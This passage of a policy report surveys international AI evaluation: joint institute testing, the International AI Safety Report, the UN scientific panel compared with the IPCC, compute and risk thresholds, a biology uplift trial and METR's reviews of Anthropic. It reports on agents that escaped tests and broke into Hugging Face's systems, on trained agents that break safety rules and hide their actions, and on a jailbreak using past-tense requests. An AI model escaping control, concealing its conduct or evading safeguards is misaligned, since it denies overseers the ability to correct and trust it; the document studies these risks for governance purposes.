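The members cannot judge a model safe from the test results because they have never agreed on a limit to compare them with. They also did not design the exercises to make that judgment. Seah and colleagues write that test results "are not the primary focus". Their report does not name the models, so a government could not use it to decide anything about a particular one.

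The samples are also small. With 156 tasks, a two-percentage-point difference in the pass rate is about three tasks, and most results come from a single run.

The methods are better established, though only for some kinds of test. The pilot showed that three institutes can get scores within two points of each other on a test with clear right answers, once they have compared their code. For hacking puzzles, the members now know which settings to fix in advance and which faults to look for. They have no similar guidance for judging an agent's conduct, since their own graders disagreed about what counts as harm. Annotators found it hard to settle consistently questions like whether an agent can safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and two countries with different privacy laws might well answer them differently.

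### Points of agreement and open questions

In February 2026 the members published the points they agreed on. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists eight of them, and NIST calls the consensus "preliminary".

Four of the points are about running a test. Evaluators should decide beforehand what they want to find out and set up the model to suit that purpose, either to show its best performance or to behave as it would in normal use. They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts, and they should give uncertainty estimates and make the test conditions realistic. Three more points are about reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods so that others can repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. The last point is that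 evaluators should consider different languages and cultures.

Writing this down matters because it gives ten governments a shared standard, and a developer that publishes a single score without explaining its prompts or settings falls short of that standard. Little of the standard is controversial, and much of it would apply to any science.

The open questions are more revealing:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
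- What should evaluators test first when money, time and staff are short?
- Which details should they share, and which would help someone to misuse a model?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools, filters and data, and not only the model inside it?

The members are far from assessing risk together, as the question about risk models shows. They wrote in their founding statement that an estimate of risk should connect to harm in the real world, but fifteen months later they had not agreed on whether evaluations need an account of that connection. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk. This is true of a mathematics test, for example, but it leaves open what to do about tests that should measure risk.

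UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes have since published their own answers to some of the questions. Canada argues for as much openness as possible, except for details such as test data on weapons or hacking. France advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, and to begin with cheap tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends realistic test environments and data, because users deal with complete applications.

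### The best-practice document of July 2026

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*, when they met in Seoul in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, who are testers outside the company that built the model. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers, and assumes that evaluators use existing tests.

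Under the guidance, an evaluator first defines the ability to be measured and explains why the test measures it. A set of science questions, for example, may measure what a model knows but not whether it could help in a laboratory. The evaluator then checks whether the test is still hard enough and whether the model might have seen the answers in training. Before relying on an automatic grader, the evaluator compares its grades with people's on a representative sample, a check that the third exercise had shown to be necessary.

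The members also resolve the problem of different prompts, which the pilot had raised. They say evaluators should always grade answers the same way for every model, but can vary prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. They also say evaluators should record every change and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. This is probably the most useful advice in the document for anyone comparing results from two countries.

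The document leaves out a great deal:

- how to interpret results
- how to build new evaluations
- red-teaming
- agents, although the members say that much of the advice applies to them too
- expert judgement of whether a model works at a professional level
- propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- uplift studies, which compare what people can do with a model and without it
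- open-world evaluations, a newer field

The omissions include the methods that governments most need for assessing severe risks. An evaluator could follow the whole document and learn little about the Seoul ministers' two examples of such risks, which are help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight. An uplift study is the most direct way to measure help with these weapons, and evasion of oversight calls for tests of agents and of propensity.

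The members had good reasons to begin with automated tests, which are cheap, common and likely to be the first that a new evaluator runs. They refer readers to other guidance on agents and uplift studies, and plan to work on agents next. But even for automated tests, they don't explain how to draw conclusions about risk from a score.

### Who designs the tests, and who runs them?

In November 2026 Adan and colleagues published a study of who controls AI evaluations. They used the reports on the three exercises to record what each institute had done. Singapore and Britain led all three and ran models in each. The United States led the pilot with them but did not take part in the third exercise, and Japan helped lead the second and ran its own tests. Australia ran models in two, and France, South Korea and the EU in one each. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a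 model in any of them.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff graded the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. However, Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform, with its own grading guide and measures. Kenya had gained a say in the content but not in the framework, a distinction that Adan and colleagues make. Setting the framework includes deciding what counts as harm and how to score it.

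Adan and colleagues caution that their study relies on published documents, so it may miss roles that the reports don't mention. Kenya and Canada may also have chosen their roles. Canada's position was similar to Kenya's, so national income alone doesn't explain the pattern.

There is a scientific case for having one institute run every test, because a single platform removes most of the small software differences that the pilot showed can change a score by six points. But this also makes faults harder to detect. In the pilot, the institutes discovered the fault in Singapore's software only because two others had run the same test. In the fraud and leakage strand of the third exercise, Singapore ran all the main tests, so a similar fault could have affected every language without anyone noticing.

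Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make exercises slower and more expensive, and the results would probably differ more at first. It would also let more countries test a model that worries them without waiting for Singapore or Britain. Nothing in the published record shows that Kenya could rerun its own ten fraud tasks when a new model comes out.

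## Who assembles the shared scientific evidence, and how does this compare with climate science?

Two groups of experts summarise research on AI risk for governments. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain launched at the Bletchley summit with the other governments' support. The other is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose members took office in February 2026. Neither runs its own tests. The usual model for such work is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research since 1988. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not approve either AI group's reports.

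### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition of the International AI Safety Report: an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the staff. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep supplying a secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

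The 2026 edition has more than 30 writers, mostly from universities and research organisations. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Government nominees, senior scientists, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, under which the chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on wording.

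Governments contribute through an Expert Advisory Panel. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one member, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN. The July 2025 list, in a notice on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, includes government science advisers, professors, civil servants and the chief technology officer of Sony. The nominees comment on drafts but cannot veto anything. When they disagree, the chair seeks a consensus and decides alone if there is none.

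A nominee who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) says that Ireland's nominee did this in the interim report, noting a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". The objection did not change the report, but readers could see who disagreed and about what.

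The rules also forbid policy recommendations. Pouget and colleagues explain that this neutrality protects a report's scientific credibility and keeps it out of political disputes. China and Britain can accept the same finding about models' hacking skills while wanting different laws. But no report can be completely neutral, because the choice of topics directs attention. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. A government that worries more about bias than about biological weapons might not consider this choice neutral.

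### What the 2026 edition found, and who backed it

Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do once people use it, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". Many tests do not measure what they are supposed to. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut. A model can also score well and still behave badly. When researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Testers also can't anticipate everything. For example, some safeguards fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense.

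Outsiders also know much less than developers do. Companies usually say little about their training data, and the leading ones have internal systems more capable than any they have released. There is little evidence on whether companies' risk management works, partly because incident reporting is so limited. Government institutes that use the same kinds of tests face the same evaluation gap.

Twenty-nine countries, including China, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. They are the countries that adopted the Bletchley Declaration, minus the United States and plus Mexico and New Zealand. The American nominee on the July 2025 list, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, does not appear in the 2026 edition. Bengio has said that the United States commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The other 29 countries' backing means only that they nominated advisers, since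 the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any government's views.

Shorter updates are meant to keep the report current between editions. Two appeared between the first and second editions, including the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into real systems. The UN panel assessed those incidents.

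### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. According to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN's telecommunications agency, its education and science agency, and its office for digital technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended a list to the General Assembly.

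The United States asked for a recorded vote, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* notes. Desmarais (2026) reports that the list passed on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The remaining 72 member states did not vote. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs.

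The panel must publish an annual report summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, it should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but it covers a much wider range of subjects, including health, farming, jobs, human rights and children's safety. The panel's first report includes successes such as AI screening in India, which has checked more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease.

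The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published that first report, a preliminary one, on 1 July. Its conclusions about testing resemble those of Bengio and colleagues. The panel adds that models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and that a growing number of tests are too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. It also looks more closely at who can assess models. Even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and 118 countries take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

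On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, on the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The panel summarised the findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned of three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal its makers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said all three had occurred together in a real system.

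The panel's immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more worried about training, because today's methods can produce agents that pursue their own aims, break safety rules they know about and hide what they are doing. Better security would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second, because a capable agent may learn to plan around it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't find the uncertainty reassuring.

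### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue, a meeting at which governments can discuss the panel's findings. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first one in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the official figures as more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

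The main result is the co-chairs' summary, which describes the discussions and the points on which views were converging. The recurring themes were the gap between countries with and without AI, technical capacity, human rights, children and cooperation. These themes match the meeting's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, to discuss cooperation and share good practice so that AI contributes to sustainable development and closes digital divides. Governments worried mainly about weapons or loss of control will find the Dialogue a slow way to establish common tests, but it reaches far more countries than the Network.

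The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will publish its next annual report ahead of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### How the IPCC does it

When the UK government published the rules for the *International AI Safety Report*, it said it had drawn on the IPCC's practice. The report most resembles the IPCC's work in its aims, such as summarising existing research and staying neutral on policy, but its procedures are very different.

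| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Experts draft an outline, and member governments approve it | The chair decides, with advice from government nominees | The General Assembly sets the mandate, and the members decide the content |
| Authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among them | The chair appoints them | The General Assembly appoints 40 members on the Secretary-General's recommendation |
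| Review | Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments on the final draft of the summary | Specialists comment on early drafts; government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society comment on a combined draft | The members reach a "broad consensus" on the text |
| Government approval | 195 governments approve the summary line by line | None | None |
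| Time between reports | Five to seven years | About a year, with shorter updates | A year, with briefs on urgent topics |

At an IPCC approval session, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend and can reject any change that contradicts those chapters. Delegates do not approve the chapters themselves line by line.

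Suppose a draft report on AI contained the sentence "Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave." A government with a large AI industry might ask to change this to "do not always reliably predict". The new wording might well survive because the scientists could hardly call it false, although it would be much less informative to a minister. But that government would then have accepted in writing that the tests have limits, and could not easily deny this later.

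### Does the comparison hold?

#### Evidence that companies keep

Climate scientists work largely with data that weather services, space agencies and universities publish, so a sceptic can download a temperature record and repeat the calculation. Nobody outside an AI company can do the same with its unpublished tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. The UN panel points out that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

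The Tech Policy Press article *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the panel for warning against relying on developers' assessments while basing its own claims about capabilities heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The criticism is fair, but without that evidence the panel would have had little to say about the newest models. Requiring peer-reviewed research would not help either, because much of the important work on AI never goes through peer review. The rules for the *International AI Safety Report* therefore allow other sources if they are of high quality.

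Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries that would collect companies' test results and usage data, remove or aggregate the sensitive parts, and pass the result to scientists. They think government testing institutes could play this role. The arrangement would need clear rules on how scientists may use the data, and probably some legal incentive for companies to provide accurate information. Without that incentive, scientists would still depend on what companies chose to share.

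#### Speed

A five-to-seven-year cycle suits climate science reasonably well, because its basic findings change slowly. A study cited by the UN panel found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that trend held for five years, the tasks would be almost 400 times as long at the slower rate and about 33,000 times as long at the faster one. Nobody knows whether it will hold, but a summary written at the start of such a cycle would be of little use for judging the models at the end of it.

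Even an annual report can become outdated within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Seven months later, Bengio announced as co-chair of the UN panel that the conditions for one had come together. Part of this change comes from different definitions of "loss of control". The February report uses the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the UN panel uses it when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July incident fits the UN panel's definition far better than the February report's, because people did stop the agents.

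The UN panel published an advance unedited version of its brief about two months after the incident. It could not have published so quickly if 195 governments had needed to approve every line. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had recommended a similar approach, with working groups reporting every six months and publishing extra reports on urgent topics.

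Governments could take their time approving a conclusion that will probably still be true in several years, such as that passing a test does not prove a model safe. But a judgement on whether the latest models can help a novice make a weapon might be out of date before delegates finished approving it.

#### Government approval

Approval makes it harder for governments to dismiss findings they have accepted. Pouget and colleagues credit it with bringing the IPCC's conclusions directly into national and international policy, but also mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the same tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Scientists need freedom from political influence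 to be credible, but governments need assessments that take political realities into account. Oweke argues that institutions lose their authority when they stop balancing these needs.

Approval by consensus would be especially difficult for AI now. The UN could appoint its panel over American objections because the General Assembly decides by vote. Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States could have held up the report by objecting to individual sentences. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, so the two governments with the greatest power to act on a blunt finding also have strong commercial reasons to soften it.

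Governments can also be involved more lightly. Pouget and colleagues describe the UN's scientific committee on radiation, to which governments supply data and comments without approving the reports. They expected this model to work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic benefits and safety standards. The AI panel is more like this committee than like the IPCC. The biodiversity equivalent of the IPCC is another possible model. Its member governments approve the summaries in less detail, and it accepts government reports and other sources that have not been peer reviewed.

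An independent panel can still fail to show where its members disagree. The UN panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that members do not necessarily endorse every point. The critic in Tech Policy Press calls this a smoothed consensus that hides what an independent panel should reveal. The Irish footnote of 2024 was more informative, although it came from a government's nominee. Forty scientists from different fields and regions surely disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, and ministers would benefit from knowing how the panel is split.

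### One body or two?

Pouget and colleagues made the most detailed case for having two bodies after a workshop in July 2024, before the UN panel existed. They argued that no single process can be fast, scientifically independent, open to every country and politically accepted at the same time. A report that covers only the most capable models will lose the interest of countries that care more about gaining access to AI, while one that covers everything will take longer and give governments more to dispute.

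They therefore wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on advanced AI, hosted permanently by the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of testing institutes. Their precedent was the Stern Review of 2006, a British government report on the economics of climate change that influenced the UN's work without being part of it. Bengio also supports having two reports. In the 2026 edition, he explained that the report's narrower scope was meant to complement the UN panel.

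The UN panel makes the strongest case for putting one body at the centre, although it calls other assessments valuable and does not ask anyone to close them. It describes the UN as the foremost forum for risks that cross borders on this scale, and says that other groups are limited by geography, a narrow field or a lack of continuity. Guterres argues that the panel lets all countries take part equally, whatever their technical capacity. With a single body, smaller countries would also have only one report to read and one set of experts to supply. Even Pouget and colleagues concede that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

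The system governments have built matches neither plan very well. Independent scientists control both of its bodies, both report about once a year, and neither gives governments the close involvement that was supposed to justify a separate UN process. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific UN report might dilute the material on risk without gaining the political acceptance that government involvement brings. The worry about dilution seems exaggerated, since the panel's September brief described loss of control in stronger terms than the *International AI Safety Report* had. The worry about political acceptance looks better founded, given the American vote.

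There is a reasonable case for keeping both the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* for now. The panel can reach countries that have no testing institute, and the report can examine a few severe risks in more depth. If one loses its funding or political support, the other can continue. Pouget and colleagues suggested that the two share advisers and staff, and to some extent they do. Besides Bengio, three members of the UN panel, from Brazil, Germany and India, advised on the report's 2026 edition. As a first step, the two bodies could agree on what "loss of control" means.

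## Which models and harms should be assessed, and how could a common threshold be set?

Governments have not settled which models a common threshold should cover or which harms should count, and they cannot apply one until they do. The easiest way to select models is by the computing power used to train them, but this is becoming less reliable as developers learn to train strong models with less. A threshold based on risk would also depend on figures that governments dispute or keep secret. The best experiments so far are much too small to show whether a model stays within a strict limit.

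### Compute, capability or size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra duties for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations. An American executive order of 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends compute only as a first filter, to find the models that deserve a closer look. Compute suits this purpose because developers can measure it easily and forecast it before training starts. Outsiders can also check it more easily than most things a developer does. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

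The same number of training operations now produces a more capable model. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models. He added that reliance on this figure had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation.

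However, another user pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

A fixed compute threshold can quickly become outdated. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach a given ability, they could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later, and with less than 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is below even the EU's threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold, and since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. But every reduction also brings in more models that pose no unusual danger.

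Developers have started to discuss other measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but cautioned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that models learn much of their skill at programming and science in a later stage of training, so two models with the same loss can differ widely in what they can do.

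Measured capability is closer to what governments care about. So far they have mostly defined frontier models by comparing them with the best models available. A model therefore stops counting as frontier once better ones appear, even though it is still just as useful to an attacker.

A fixed list of dangerous abilities avoids that problem, but a regulator would have to test every model to find out which ones need testing. The tests can also be too easy. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026).

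The size of the developer is the simplest criterion, since revenue appears in a company's accounts. California's law SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares universities and start-ups a lot of paperwork. But a small company can build a dangerous model, especially by adapting someone else's, and a large one may build only harmless models. Size therefore makes sense only together with another criterion, as in Anthropic's proposal. Governments could require a short set of capability tests for models above a low compute threshold, then use the results to decide which models need a full assessment.

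### Other disputes about scope

A developer's safeguards lose most of their effect once people download an open-weight model. An assessor should therefore test such a model without them, and with as much extra training as an attacker could afford. Tested this way, the model would exceed a risk limit at a lower level of ability than one that stays on its developer's servers. Supporters of open models can fairly object that this penalises the developers whose work is easiest to check. Most of the models in the Network's joint exercises were open, and any institute could run them without asking permission. One way to treat both kinds equally is to set a single risk limit and count only the safeguards that would still work after release.

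A more recent dispute concerns developers' own use of their models. Developers use new models in their research before releasing them, so an assessment just before release comes too late for some risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted some outside scrutiny of the agents they used internally when they took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

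Companies will probably resist binding rules on internal use more than rules on release, because delaying internal use slows their research as well as their sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin complained that one of Anthropic's two safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

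Military systems are almost entirely outside the discussion. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments have not promised in any of the frontier AI declarations to let others test the systems their armed forces use. Such tests would show rivals what those forces can do. But armed forces also buy and adapt general-purpose models, and governments could assess those models before the military adapts them. These assessments would not detect dangerous abilities that the military later adds or show the effects of removing safeguards.

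According to UK AISI, the Network's members agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but they did not settle how to do so. Results for a model apply to every product built on it. Results for a system are more realistic but may become outdated when the developer changes a filter. For severe risks, a sensible starting point is to test the model with good tools and without its filters, because attackers will look for the best tools and for ways around the filters. Assessors can then test how much the filters help.

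Many governments worry more about discrimination, job losses or disinformation than about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. These harms are already occurring, and including them could attract countries that see little benefit in an agreement focused on weapons. But a threshold only works for harms that assessors can count and trace to a particular model. Unfair hiring decisions, for example, accumulate over years and depend on how each employer uses the software, so testing a model before release reveals little about them. Separate rules would probably suit these social harms better.

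However, the boundary isn't entirely sharp. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that the companies' 2024 policies covered persuasion as well as weapons and hacking. A very persuasive model could help a fraudster or a political campaign, or it could manipulate its own overseers.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

In Seoul ministers planned to identify thresholds without saying how. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a method with three steps:

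1. Decide how much risk is tolerable, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm.
2. Build risk models, which trace the paths from a model's abilities to that harm. Nobody can trace every path for a general-purpose technology, so assessors would begin with a few important ones.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards, and make that level the capability threshold.

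Developers and regulators would then mainly test for the ability. The risk limit would inform the capability threshold but not dictate it.

Under British nuclear regulation, a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Governments could also set two limits for AI and allow a model between them to go on sale if its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. This would require less precision than a single line between safe and unsafe.

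Starting from risk lets governments measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Someone who sets capability thresholds by intuition may accept a hundred times more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after the tests that the result is acceptable, but it increases the temptation to underestimate the risk.

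Companies have mostly skipped the first step. They usually ask whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, but not how likely that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. That developer defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not give a probability for any specific risk.

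Scientists cannot choose a numerical threshold for governments, because setting one requires weighing harms against benefits such as new medicines, deciding how much safeguards may cost, and judging what to do when all of these are uncertain.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without AI. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years. Governments decide that a new model may add at most 0.0001 a year to this number.

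Divided among ten attempts, the tolerated 0.0001 allows each group's chance of success to rise by 0.00001. It may therefore rise from 0.01% to 0.011%, an increase of 10%. If only one group makes an attempt each year, its chance may rise by the full 0.0001, to 0.02%, so the model may double it. In general:

permitted increase = tolerated added risk ÷ (attempts a year × chance of success without the model)

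The table applies this formula to other assumptions, with the same tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 a year.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success without the model | Highest permitted chance with it | Permitted increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.011% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0101% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.101% | 1% |

If two governments tolerate the same risk, but one expects 100 attempts and the other expects one, the first would allow a hundredth of the uplift that the second would. Estimates of the number of attempts come largely from intelligence agencies, which rarely share them widely. Publishing an estimate would also reveal to attackers how many of them the agency had noticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds is uncertain because there have been very few serious attempts to learn from.

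The formula also leaves out the possibility that a model encourages more people to try. In the case with ten groups, one more group would use up the entire tolerated risk, even if the model gave nobody any real help. Governments would also have to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If ten successive models each raised the chance of success by the permitted 0.001 percentage points, the chance would double. Finally, the formula counts an attack that kills a hundred people the same as one that kills a million, so a real limit would need to include severity.

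Still, governments can agree on a capability threshold without agreeing on the inputs. Suppose one government expects ten attempts a year and tolerates an added risk of 1 in 10,000, while another expects one attempt and tolerates only 1 in 100,000. If both put the chance of success at 0.01%, both would permit an increase of 10%. They could adopt the same threshold and keep their reasons secret. The agreement would be fragile, because either government might later change its estimate and want a different threshold without being able to explain why.

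### Who pays for a mistake?

If the threshold is too lenient, the harm falls on the victims of an attack, who may live in countries that had no part in setting it. A court might hold the developer liable, but no company could pay for all the damage a pandemic would cause. If the threshold is too strict, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful tool. Some of those customers are biologists working on vaccines or security teams looking for flaws before criminals find them, so a threshold that is too strict can also lead to deaths.

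Countries with large AI companies would bear much of the burden of a strict threshold, but they would share the harm from a lenient one with the rest of the world. Their governments therefore have a reason to prefer lenient thresholds even if they assess the risk honestly.

Companies and researchers would complain within weeks if the threshold were too strict, but a threshold that was too lenient could go unnoticed for decades. In the example with ten groups, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is 99% without the model, and would still be 98% with a model that doubled the risk. Ten years without a successful attack would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the threshold was right, so governments have to rely on measurements.

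### The biology trial

Assessing weapons risks requires an uplift study, which the Network's guidance does not cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a version in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

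The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide (0.24 to 2.62). AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

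The trial was too small to test a limit like the one in the worked example. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need roughly 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative increase from a success rate of 6.6%. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people per group, which is expensive but possible. The participants also worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so their success rate can't be taken as an attacker's.

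The trial also gives reason to be careful with expert judgement, the obvious substitute. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both rates, and particularly the effect of AI.

Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and users have had more practice with them. Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", as Mowshowitz quotes him. His message gave no figures, so other governments cannot use it to set a threshold, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as current.

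### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Loss of control is even harder to measure because the danger comes from the model's own conduct, so researchers can't compare an attacker's results with and without AI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report are the best evidence of how an outside expert judges such a risk.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, a reason that will weaken as models improve, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on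 the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove passages, but removed nothing.

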